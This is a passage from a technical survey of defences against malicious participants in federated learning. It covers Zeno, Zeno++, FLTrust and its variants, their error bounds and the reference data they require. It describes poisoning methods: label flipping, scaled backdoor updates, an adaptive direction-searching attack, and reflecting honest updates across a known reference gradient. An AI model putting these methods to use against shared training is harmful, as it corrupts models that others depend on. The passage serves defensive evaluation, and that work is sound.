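They also give a simple argument for trusting a low loss. Suppose the reference loss is always within δ of the true loss, and the server keeps only the model with the lowest reference loss. That model's reference loss is no higher than any honest model's. Since each model's reference loss can be off by at most δ, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the best honest model's, even if an attacker sent it. If δ is 0.05, an attacker can raise the true loss by at most 0.1 this way.

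Averaging several honest models gives a better model than keeping only one. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) starts with the lowest-loss model and adds the others in order of increasing loss. The server tests the average after each addition and stops when adding a model fails to lower the loss. With mildly non-IID data and 8 of 10 participants flipping labels, *FedGreed* reached 52.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the median reached 8.6 percent. Without an attack, *FedGreed* reached 64.0 percent.

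FedGreed failed when the participants' data were very different. On Fashion-MNIST, three participants sending noisy updates reduced its accuracy to 19.4 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for the median and 79.8 percent for Multi-Krum. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest participant's update, if trained on very skewed data, may reduce the reference loss so little that a malicious update scores about as well.

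Cross-entropy can even favour a model that has learned nothing over an honest participant's model. Suppose the honest participant has examples of only two out of ten classes. After training, its model may give the correct label a probability of only 0.001 on examples from the other eight. If the reference dataset has equal numbers of each class, the model's average loss is at least 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.5. A model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. This problem is likely to get worse as participants do more training between rounds, because their models have longer to specialise.

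Dropping a fixed share of the updates can also do more harm than good. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) use a score based on a successor to Zeno and discard the lower-scoring half of the updates each round. They combine the rest with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to the updates is smallest. The server can then train the result a little further on its own reference data. For CIFAR-10, those data were 900 images from another collection that had no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for one of their non-IID settings.

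| Malicious participants | Neither measure | Dropping half | Server training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| 30 percent | 66.1 | 56.6 | 66.3 | 70.3 |
| 60 percent | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 53.6 |

When 30 percent of participants were malicious, dropping half the updates lowered accuracy by almost ten points. The server sampled 20 participants a round, about 6 of them malicious, so even a perfect ranking would have discarded about 4 honest updates, and the geometric median could already handle 6 malicious ones. At 60 percent, a typical round had 12 malicious participants. Dropping 10 malicious updates would leave 2 among the remaining 10, but the ranking was evidently not good enough until the server also trained on its own data. A model trained only on those data reached about 22 percent accuracy, so they couldn't have produced the improvement alone.

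A validator can also avoid a strict cut-off by weighting updates according to the evidence. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* describes RankGuard, a method for a search engine that runs on its users' own devices. Each device tests the models it receives on its user's past searches and clicks. For each search, it subtracts its current model's score from the received model's, and it then computes

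*t* = √*n* × (mean difference)/(standard deviation of the differences)

where *n* is the number of searches. An improvement thus counts for more if it is consistent or if many searches support it. The received model gets the weight 1/(1 + *e*^(−4*t*)) and the current model gets the rest. If the two models do equally well, each has a weight of one half. With 100 searches, a mean improvement of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, *t* is 1 and the received model gets 98 percent of the weight. By the usual standards of statistics, a *t* of 1 is weak evidence, so in practice the rule comes close to accepting or rejecting models outright.

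### Computing cost

The validator scores an update by running the updated model on every reference example. This requires forward passes, which compute the model's answers, but not the backward passes that training uses to compute gradients. With 100 participants and 100 reference examples, a round takes 10,100 forward passes: 100 for each participant's update and 100 for the current model.

Zeno greatly reduces this computation by using small samples. With 20 participants and four samples, the server runs 21 models on four examples each, or 84 forward passes. Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes 190 distance calculations. Xie and colleagues count a forward pass and a distance calculation as roughly equal, since both take time proportional to the number of parameters. By this count, Zeno needs less computation than Krum and about four times as much as the median. Each participant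 trained on 100 examples a round, so the server still did less work than any one participant.

The comparison understates how much computation Zeno needs for many modern models. An image network applies the same parameters at many positions in a picture, and a language model reuses most of its parameters for every token, or word fragment, of a text. One forward pass can therefore take hundreds of times as much computation as one distance calculation. This matters for systems such as Gauntlet, which scores contributions to openly trained language models by the change in loss.

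Each update can instead be compared with a gradient computed from the reference data. RankGuard's developers timed the scoring of one received model on a single processor core. With a small neural network and 1,000 past searches, their forward-only method took 0.78 seconds, while adapted versions of two gradient-based methods, FLTrust and ZenoPS, took 8.3 and 8.2 seconds. Much of this gap is specific to search, because the slower methods recompute a correction for the order in which results appeared on the page, while RankGuard reuses stored values. In this test, the slower methods also had to compute a new reference update for every model received. A central server can compute one per round and use it for all participants, so with enough participants the gradient-based approach takes less computation.

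### Zeno++ and asynchronous training

Zeno waits for every participant's update and then ranks them. In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so it doesn't have to wait for slow participants, but it also has no other updates to rank the new one against. Several updates in a row may also come from the same attacker. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) makes four changes to Zeno to address these problems.

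The server accepts an update if its score is at least −γε, a fixed threshold in which ε is a small constant. Before scoring, the server rescales the update *u* to the length of *v*, the gradient it computed from its own validation data. Instead of measuring the fall in loss, it estimates it as γ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. This estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate along the step, and with it the server doesn't have to run the model again for every update. The server recomputes *v* only occasionally, for instance after every ten accepted updates.

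In the earlier example, *v* is 10, so the estimated fall in loss for an update of 10 is 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10, close to the true 9.5. For an update of 190, the estimate would be 190, which is far too high because it leaves out the overshoot. Rescaling prevents this error by shrinking the update from 190 to 10 before the server scores or applies it.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with ten participants and set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation. Malicious participants sent their gradients multiplied by −10. With four malicious participants, Zeno++ learned only slightly more slowly than undefended training did without an attack. With eight, it learned even more slowly but kept improving, while undefended training and an earlier defence called Kardam failed. Xie and colleagues also trained a model on the validation images alone, and it did much worse than Zeno++, so the participants'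 gradients improved the model beyond what the server could have achieved with those images alone. However, the server rejected about half of all honest gradients.

Once the server has rescaled an update, its length no longer affects the score. Both vectors have length ‖*v*‖, so their inner product is ‖*v*‖² cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and the acceptance rule becomes

cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖*v*‖²

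Zeno++ was designed to estimate the change in loss with less computation, but its test ends up checking an update's direction. With the settings from the experiments (ρ = 0.002, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1) and a validation gradient *v* of length 1, the server accepts any update whose cosine with *v* is at least −0.08, which allows an angle of up to about 95 degrees. If ‖*v*‖² shrinks to 0.1 late in training, the limit falls to −0.98 and almost any direction passes, although each accepted step is then also small.

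## Scoring an update by its direction

FLTrust weights each update according to the angle that Zeno++ uses to accept or reject updates, and it ignores the update's length.

*ByGARS* (2020) had already derived participants' weights from a small auxiliary dataset. It assumes that an honest gradient will probably form a small angle with a gradient computed on trusted examples, since both estimate the true gradient. *ByGARS* limits this assumption to models that are still far from their optimum. Near the optimum, the true gradient is almost zero, so each estimate is mostly noise and the angle between them reveals little.

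### FLTrust step by step

In each round, the participants train on their own data and send their updates. The server trains on the reference dataset with the same starting model and settings, which gives it an update of its own, *g*₀. (Updates are again changes to add to the parameters.) The score of participant *k*'s update *u*ₖ is its cosine with *g*₀, or zero if the cosine is negative:

*s*ₖ = max(0, ⟨*u*ₖ, *g*₀⟩ / (‖*u*ₖ‖·‖*g*₀‖))

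The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of *g*₀,

*v*ₖ = (‖*g*₀‖/‖*u*ₖ‖)·*u*ₖ

and takes the average, weighted by score:

*g* = (*s*₁·*v*₁ + *s*₂·*v*₂ + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Finally, it adds α·*g* to the model, where α is the learning rate.

Take a model with two parameters, and let *g*₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5. Four participants send updates:

| Update | Cosine with *g*₀ | Score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
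|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 41% |
| (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 5) | 34% |
| (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| (50, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (5, 0) | 25% |

The scores add up to 2.36. Dividing the weighted sum, (6.84, 6.88), by this total gives about (2.90, 2.92). A plain mean of the four updates is (6, −8.75), which moves the second parameter in the wrong direction.

The combined step can't be longer than *g*₀, because it is an average of vectors of that length. It always points at least partly in the direction of *g*₀. If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the version in *Federated Art Chase* applies *g*₀ instead.

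The formula doesn't use the number of training examples, so a participant can't gain weight by overstating how much data it has. But a hospital with 50 scans can count as much as one with 50,000, and every fake participant an attacker registers can get a full share.

### Partial weights

Unlike Zeno, FLTrust doesn't require knowing how many participants may be faulty, but it usually leaves a suspicious update with some influence. In the example, (50, 0) still has a quarter of the weight after rescaling. Without that update, the result would be (2.18, 3.91), about 8 degrees to one side of *g*₀. Including it moves the result to about 8 degrees on the other side. The score doesn't show whether the sender is an attacker or an honest participant with unusual data.

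The part of an update along *g*₀ helps training, so the damage comes from the part at right angles to it. Before the division by the total score, an update with score *s* contributes a sideways part whose length is *s*·√(1 − *s*²) times that of *g*₀. The best angle for an attacker is 45 degrees, where the score is about 0.71 and this factor reaches its maximum of 0.5. The update (50, 0) has a factor of 0.48, which is close to the maximum.

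Honest participants can score much lower than in the example. In *Federated Art Chase*, which fine-tunes a model that is already accurate, honest participants scored 0.38 to 0.43 on average and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. All ten participants scored above zero in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. When five of the ten were planting a backdoor, those five received 26.6 percent of the weight, compared with 50.1 percent under plain averaging. The malicious participants kept positive scores because most of their training examples were clean.

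Noise can explain why honest participants score so far below 1. Suppose *g*₀ and an honest update contain the same useful part, plus separate noise. In a model with many parameters, random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the useful part. If the noise in each update is as long as the useful part, their cosine is about 1/2, and if it is twice as long, their cosine is about 1/5.

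An attacker who knows *g*₀ can avoid this noise and outscore honest participants. If eight honest participants score 0.4 and two attackers craft updates that score 0.7, the attackers get 30 percent of the weight, more than their 20 percent share of the participants. The weights also depend only on relative scores, so a participant that scores 0.01 gets all the weight if everyone else scores zero.

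*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* criticizes FLTrust for lowering the weight of a deviating update without correcting its direction, and for discarding any update with a negative cosine similarity even though it may contain useful information. The paper's method corrects the direction, and it worked better than FLTrust's scores against reversed updates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correction presumably makes the model depend more on the reference dataset.

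### Results on six datasets

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 reference examples and 20 percent of participants malicious. They used two versions of MNIST (one IID and one non-IID), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, motion-sensor data from 30 people's phones, and CH-MNIST, which contains tissue images from colorectal cancer patients. The table gives error rates. "Worst attack" means the most damaging of four attacks: flipped labels, Fang and colleagues' attacks on Krum and on the trimmed mean, and an adaptive attack designed for FLTrust.

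| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Median, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Phone sensors | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

FLTrust under attack was at most 0.04 worse than plain averaging without an attack. In these runs, the reference examples came from the same distribution as the participants' combined data, and the experiment in *XFED* showed that this favours FLTrust.

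The FLTrust paper also tested a backdoor attack. Malicious participants trained on examples with a trigger and then multiplied their updates by the total number of participants, so that averaging wouldn't dilute them. With FLTrust, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on at most 3 percent of triggered test examples. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded every time on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the non-IID version of MNIST. But FLTrust rescales every update, which makes it easy to counter an attack that relies on very long ones, so the result is weak evidence about backdoors that don't depend on length.

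In the adaptive attack, which is a harder test, the attacker knows *g*₀ and every honest update. Making an update longer doesn't help against FLTrust, so the attacker searches only for directions that push the combined update as far as possible from where it would otherwise go. The attacker starts with the updates used against the trimmed mean and adjusts each one 100 times, each time making a small random change and measuring its effect on the result. FLTrust still stayed close to the accuracy that undefended training reaches without an attack when 40 percent of participants were malicious, and on three of the six datasets it did so at 60 percent. Against the older attacks, it withstood 90 percent malicious participants on non-IID MNIST.

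These figures are not a worst case, because the networks have more than 100,000 parameters and a hundred random changes can explore only a tiny part of that space. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes one in which malicious updates keep high scores while pushing the model in a consistent direction over many rounds.

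The CIFAR-10 results are also in doubt. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, started from an official implementation of FLTrust and got results similar to the original paper's on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their FLTrust model reached only 53 percent accuracy without an attack, compared with 82 percent in the original. The attack on Krum, which had no effect on FLTrust in the original, lowered their model's accuracy to 32 percent. They suspect that the original used a starting model or a preprocessing step that the paper doesn't mention.

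### What each step contributes

Cao and colleagues also removed or changed one part of FLTrust at a time and measured the error on non-IID MNIST.

| Version | No attack | Attack on trimmed mean | Scaled backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
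| *g*₀ averaged in with a score of 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Training on the reference data alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |

Setting negative scores to zero matters most. If the server kept them in the worked example, the update (−3, −4) would have a score of −1, and multiplying the update by its score would give (3, 4), which points in the right direction. But the total score would fall from 2.36 to 1.36, and the result would be (7.24, 8.00), more than twice as long as *g*₀. As the total approaches zero, the step can become very large. With non-IID data, some honest updates can have negative cosines, which may be why the version that keeps negative scores did badly even without an attack.

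Rescaling mainly stops attacks that use long updates. Lengthening short updates made little difference, changing error rates by at most 0.01. The argument for doing so is that short updates are more likely to be honest, so lengthening them reduces the attacker's influence. However, any participant, including an attacker, can send a short update, and FLTrust will lengthen it.

Averaging *g*₀ in with the other updates made the results slightly worse under most conditions and raised the error to 0.94 under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues explain that *g*₀ comes from only 100 examples but has the highest possible score, so it takes weight away from honest participants. This explains the small decline but does not obviously explain the result under the adaptive attack.

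A model trained only on the 100 reference examples had an error of 0.21. The participants' updates reduced this to 0.05, so the reference dataset was good enough to judge contributions, though far too small to replace them.

### The theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem that covers any number of malicious participants. It concerns the distance between the model's parameters and the best possible ones. After *t* rounds, with high probability,

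distance ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ × (starting distance) + 12αΔ/ρ

If ρ is between 0 and 1, the first term vanishes over time and the second remains. The quantity Δ measures how far the reference gradient at the optimum can be from the true one:

Δ = σ·√(2/*N*)·√(*d*·ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

Here *N* is the number of reference examples, *d* the number of parameters, σ a measure of how much gradients vary between examples, and δ the probability that the bound fails.

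The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It also assumes that the reference examples and all the participants' data come from one distribution. None of the six experiments meets both conditions. The only IID dataset was used to train a neural network, whose loss isn't convex. Logistic regression, the only simple model, was trained on the phone data, which differ from person to person.

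The remaining error is also too big to be useful for large models, because it grows with √(*d*/*N*). With 100,000 parameters and 100 reference examples, Δ is about 60σ. Reducing Δ to σ would take about 360,000 reference examples, enough to train a good model without any participants.

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, find the same √(*d*/*N*) growth in the error bounds of Zeno, Zeno++ and two other methods that use reference data. They note that this is hardly better than training on the reference data alone. Their method finds the few directions in which the submitted updates vary by a suspicious amount. It uses the reference data only for those directions and the average of the remaining updates for all others, so the error depends much less on the number of parameters.

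The FLTrust theorem has a more basic problem, because ρ is never positive. Let *L* and μ be the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. Then

ρ = 1 − √(1 − μ²/(4*L*²)) − 2α*L* − (a further positive term)

The proof sets the learning rate α to μ/(2*L*²), so 2α*L* equals μ/*L*, a ratio *x* between 0 and 1. Since √(1 − *x*²/4) is at least 1 − *x*²/4, ρ is less than *x*²/4 − *x*, which is negative. The factor 1 − ρ is therefore greater than 1, and the first term of the bound grows every round instead of vanishing. The same argument gives a negative ρ for every other learning rate.

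No proof could establish the claim for an arbitrary number of attackers, because it can fail when every participant is malicious. Suppose that the loss is half the squared distance from the optimum, *g*₀ is exactly right and α is 1/2. The malicious participants all send the same update, which has a cosine of 0.1 with *g*₀. Together they have all the weight, so each round multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5² = 1.15. The model moves about 7 percent further from the optimum every round, even though every update passes the test. A valid guarantee would have to limit the attackers' share of the total score. So far, the evidence for FLTrust is experimental.

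### If every participant can compute *g*₀

With a shared reference dataset, each participant can compute *g*₀ and recompute the score of any update it receives. This requires everyone to use the same random seed, because FLTrust trains on a random batch of the reference examples in each round. Training on this second batch roughly doubles each participant's work, while participants do no extra work if only the server computes *g*₀.

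*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) uses a public reference dataset to run FLTrust without a server. Each participant computes *g*₀, scales its own update to length 1, then applies the rotation that would bring *g*₀ onto the first axis. In the worked example, (4, 3) becomes (0.96, −0.28), and (50, 0) becomes (0.6, −0.8). The first coordinate of the result is the score, so nobody has to calculate a cosine. The format cannot represent a negative first coordinate, so a participant whose cosine is negative sends a placeholder with a score of zero.

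The participants split their updates into encrypted shares and send them to a randomly chosen committee. The committee checks that each update has length 1 and computes the weighted sum without seeing any individual update. The committee has 121 members, enough to make it almost certain that at least two thirds are honest, provided that attackers don't control too many participants. Two simpler defences in the same framework needed committees of only 46. Aggregation with FLTrust took about six times as long per round as with the faster of the two, but FLTrust needed far fewer rounds. Franzese and colleagues found that the modified FLTrust was about as accurate as the original.

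A shared copy also reveals *g*₀ to attackers. Zhao and Wan assume that the reference data stay secret and describe an attack that works if they don't, in which half the participants send mirror images of the honest updates. Against FLTrust, an attacker who could also see the honest updates could reflect each one across the line through *g*₀. The reflection of (4, 3) is (1.76, 4.68), and both score 0.96. Their average is (2.88, 3.84), which points exactly along *g*₀. If half the participants sent reflections of the other half's updates, the model would learn only what it could from the reference dataset, which in the MNIST test meant an error of 0.21. Cao and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker both *g*₀ and the honest updates, so their results against that attacker apply to a shared copy as much as to a secret one.

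A participant can also exploit this score without meaning to harm the model. If it has the reference dataset, it can skip training on its own data and submit *g*₀, which gets the maximum score of 1. If honest participants score about 0.4, this free rider gets about two and a half times the weight of any of them. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that agree with the reference data, so a participant that has learned something new from its own data will usually score lower than the free rider.

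### One reference dataset per group

A single *g*₀ is a poor standard if the participants' data differ widely. *FoggyTrust* groups participants with similar data and gives each group a local server, or "fog node", with its own reference dataset. Each fog node runs FLTrust within its group. A central server then combines the groups' results by plain averaging or with a method for non-IID data, either FedAdam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, or SCAFFOLD, which corrects for models drifting towards their local data.

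Rassou and Gonzalez tested this with 100 participants in ten groups of ten. Half of each participant's examples came from one class, which was the same for everyone in a group. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the attack runs, 20 percent of participants were malicious.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, averaging | FoggyTrust, FedAdam | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
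| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Designed for Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 49.2 |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 32.6 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaled backdoor | 50.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| Flipped labels | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 51.4 |

FoggyTrust did much better against the two attacks that manipulate direction, but all three versions were worse than FLTrust against flipped labels. A participant that trains on wrong labels produces a plausible update, and several such participants produce updates that agree with one another. Rassou and Gonzalez point out that a fog node compares only ten updates, so a few malicious ones that score too high have more effect than they would among a hundred.

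An attacker could make this worse by choosing which groups its participants join. Ten malicious participants spread among 100 are a small minority. If all ten join the same group, they control its result, and the central server combines that result with the others without giving it a trust score.

The comparison with FLTrust is also uneven, because FoggyTrust had 1,000 reference examples, 100 for each of its ten fog nodes, while FLTrust had 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the fog nodes, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3 to 78.8 percent. FLTrust reached 95.2 percent with the same 100 examples in one dataset. Grouping therefore seems worthwhile only if someone can collect a full reference dataset for every group.

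Rassou and Gonzalez also tried a more realistic task, identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Karoo, the Kruger and the Serengeti, with one group for each region. The attack on the trimmed mean lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8 to 43.0 percent, but FoggyTrust's only from 64.6 to 60.3 percent. However, plain averaging beat both, with and without attacks. Training lasted only 200 rounds, so the ranking might change with longer runs. They suggest that weather, light and camera position vary so much within each region that even a regional reference dataset is a poor guide to what an honest update looks like.

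## How large and how representative the dataset must be

FLTrust usually used 100 reference examples, and Zeno tested each update on only four. Small reference datasets are easy to collect and check, but they produce noisy scores and can miss whole categories of data. Adding examples reduces the noise, but the dataset will still miss those categories unless some of the new examples come from them.

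### Sampling error

Accuracy on a reference dataset is an estimate of accuracy on all the data the model will meet. If the dataset is a random sample of *n* examples and the model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model is 90 percent accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and about 0.95 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

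*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) justifies such error bars with the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that these error bars are usually much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred examples. In the extreme case, if a model gets all 100 examples right, the formula gives an error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 97 percent would get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time.

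A validator mostly needs to know whether an update improves the model, which is easier to measure than accuracy itself. If the validator tests the old and new models on the same examples, the variance (squared standard error) of the difference between their scores *A* and *B* is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term is large when the two models tend to fail on the same examples. A dataset with unusually many hard examples lowers both scores, and much of this error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison in general, because it gives more precision without requiring more examples.

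Suppose the current model gets 90 of 100 examples right, and an update corrects three mistakes but introduces one, raising accuracy to 92 percent. If the validator tested the two models on separate sets of 100 examples, the standard error of the difference would be 4 points. When both models are tested on the same examples, only the four changed answers affect the difference, and the standard error is 2 points, which is still as large as the improvement. With 1,000 examples and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.63 points, and the improvement would be clear.

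Detecting small improvements takes far more examples. If an update changes 2 percent of the answers and raises accuracy by half a percentage point, the validator needs about 3,200 examples for the improvement to be twice the standard error.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured the benefit of pairing for image models on variously altered images. With digital corruptions, pairing cut the variance of the measured change in accuracy to about a third, which makes the standard error about 40 percent smaller. For the model's probability for the correct class, the variance fell to a fifth. This is another reason to score updates by loss, which depends on that probability, rather than by error rate.

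Pairing doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of examples. If a validator uses the same 100 examples in every round, an honest participant whose data happen to match them poorly is at a disadvantage throughout training. If the validator drew a fresh sample in each round, this chance disadvantage would average out.

### Missing classes

A class that makes up 1 percent of the data has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 100 examples. The chance falls to 5 percent with 300 examples and 0.7 percent with 500. If a task has 100 equally common classes, a random sample of 100 examples will miss 37 of them on average.

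### Experiments on size

Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's reference dataset from 50 to 500 examples on non-IID MNIST. Increasing it beyond the usual 100 examples reduced the error under attack only slightly.

In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) tested the effects of the reference dataset's size and content on CIFAR-10. Their method weights compressed updates by how well they align with a reference gradient and penalizes longer updates. The participants had IID data, and 60 percent of them flipped labels. The table gives accuracy in percent over 100 rounds.

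| Reference dataset | Best round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images, all ten classes | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| 500 images, all ten classes | 84.1 | 67.4 |
| 1,000 images, all ten classes | 83.9 | 62.2 |
| 1,500 images, all ten classes | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 images, all ten classes | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| 1,500 images in greyscale | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| 1,500 images, strongly altered | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 1,500 images, five classes | 82.8 | 63.6 |
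| 1,500 images, two classes | 16.0 | 10.2 |

Dataset size made almost no difference to the best accuracy, but training with 1,000 images or fewer was unstable in later rounds. To benefit from the best round, an operator needs reliable test data to identify it and must keep the model from that round.

Shestakov and colleagues conclude that the dataset must cover every class. The two-class result supports this, since the model did little better than guessing. The five-class result is weaker evidence, because its final accuracy of 63.6 percent is slightly higher than the 62.2 percent reached with 1,000 images from all ten classes. Accuracy may have been unusually low in the last round of both runs.

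These experiments needed far fewer examples than the sampling calculation suggests, probably because the attacks were crude. A validator can tell a participant with flipped labels from an honest one without being able to detect a half-point difference in accuracy. Wrongly rejecting a few honest updates also does little harm when other participants have similar data.

A harder task needs more examples. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (2026), each node sets aside some of its own labelled data to learn which neighbours' models to rely on. Using the neighbours' models raised accuracy by 3.5 points when each node set aside 5 percent of its data, or about 50 examples, and by 9.5 points when it set aside 20 percent. At 30 percent, the loss of training data outweighed the benefit of judging neighbours more accurately.

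A larger dataset also can't make up for examples from the wrong source. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) proves an error bound for BANT, a method that weights updates by how much they lower the loss on reference data. One term in the bound comes from the dataset's limited size and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of reference examples. Another term measures how much the honest participants' data differ from one another and does not depend on *N*.

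They also tested BANT on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 recordings from a public collection as the reference dataset. Without an attack, the F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation was 0.83; this score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When 60 percent of the hospitals flipped labels, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.04 for undefended training. A small outside dataset was therefore enough for this condition, but atrial fibrillation is a common heart rhythm disorder, so the test is weak evidence about rare ones.

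### Experiments on skewed datasets

Cao and colleagues also drew a chosen share of FLTrust's 100 reference examples from a single class and the rest evenly from the others. The table gives error rates. "Matched" means the reference dataset had the same mix of classes as the participants' combined data.

| Dataset and attack | Matched | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
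| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MNIST (non-IID), no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST (non-IID), adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CH-MNIST, no attack | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| CH-MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an error of 0.90. On CIFAR-10, the model did no better than this, even without an attacker, when 80 percent of the reference dataset came from one class. At 60 percent, the model was nearly normal without an attack but failed under one. An operator who tested the 60 percent dataset only without an attack would therefore think it was adequate.

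FLTrust scores updates by their direction, and a skewed dataset produces a reference update that mainly trains the model to recognise one class. Participants with many examples of that class then get higher scores. The other classes also have very few examples. When 80 percent of the dataset comes from one class, the other nine share 20 examples, or about two each. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the skew from the effect of having so few examples, so it's unclear whether a larger dataset with the same skew would work better.

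The Purchase experiment in *XFED* found a more gradual decline.

| Share from one class | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy lost to an attack by 20% of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 8.8 points |
| 30% | 71.5% | 10.0 points |
| 50% | 68.5% | 10.3 points |
| 70% | 61.9% | 14.8 points |
| 90% | 60.2% | 17.1 points |

Purchase has 100 classes, so even the 10 percent setting gives one class ten times its equal share. At 90 percent, only ten examples are left for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes are missing. The model still reached 60 percent accuracy, so it must have learned many classes that its reference dataset didn't contain. Evidently, the reference dataset doesn't always need to cover every class, at least when there is no attack. CIFAR-10 models did much worse with an unbalanced reference dataset, so an operator can't assume that a limit found on one task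 will hold on another.

### Rejecting honest participants

A skewed reference dataset affects participants unequally. Consider a group of hospitals training a model to read scans, where 2 percent of all patients have a rare disease. One specialist hospital sees most of these patients. Its update would change the model's accuracy as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Common cases (98% of patients) | 90% | 89% |
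| Rare cases (2% of patients) | 20% | 80% |
| All patients | 88.6% | 88.8% |

The update is worth accepting, but it can fail on a reference dataset of 100 random scans. It causes about one extra mistake among the common cases, while each rare scan adds only 0.6 correct answers on average. The dataset therefore needs at least two rare scans for the update to pass on average, and there is a 40 percent chance that it has fewer. With 1,000 random scans, the chance of having too few rare scans is still about 22 percent. If a dataset with too few is never changed, the hospital's later updates will probably fail for the same reason, and the model will go on misreading most of the rare scans.

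If only 1 percent of patients had the disease, the same update would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points. Testing on a perfectly representative dataset would then correctly lead the hospitals to reject it, and more random examples would only make the rejection more certain. But the hospitals might still want a model that recognises the disease. They have to choose how much rare cases should count, because sampling doesn't determine that.

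*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) measured how often defences wrongly flag honest participants on five image datasets with non-IID data. With no attackers present, FLTrust flagged between 11 and 25 percent of participants, depending on the dataset. FLAME, which uses no reference data, flagged 35 to 44 percent, and DeepSight flagged at most 8 percent.

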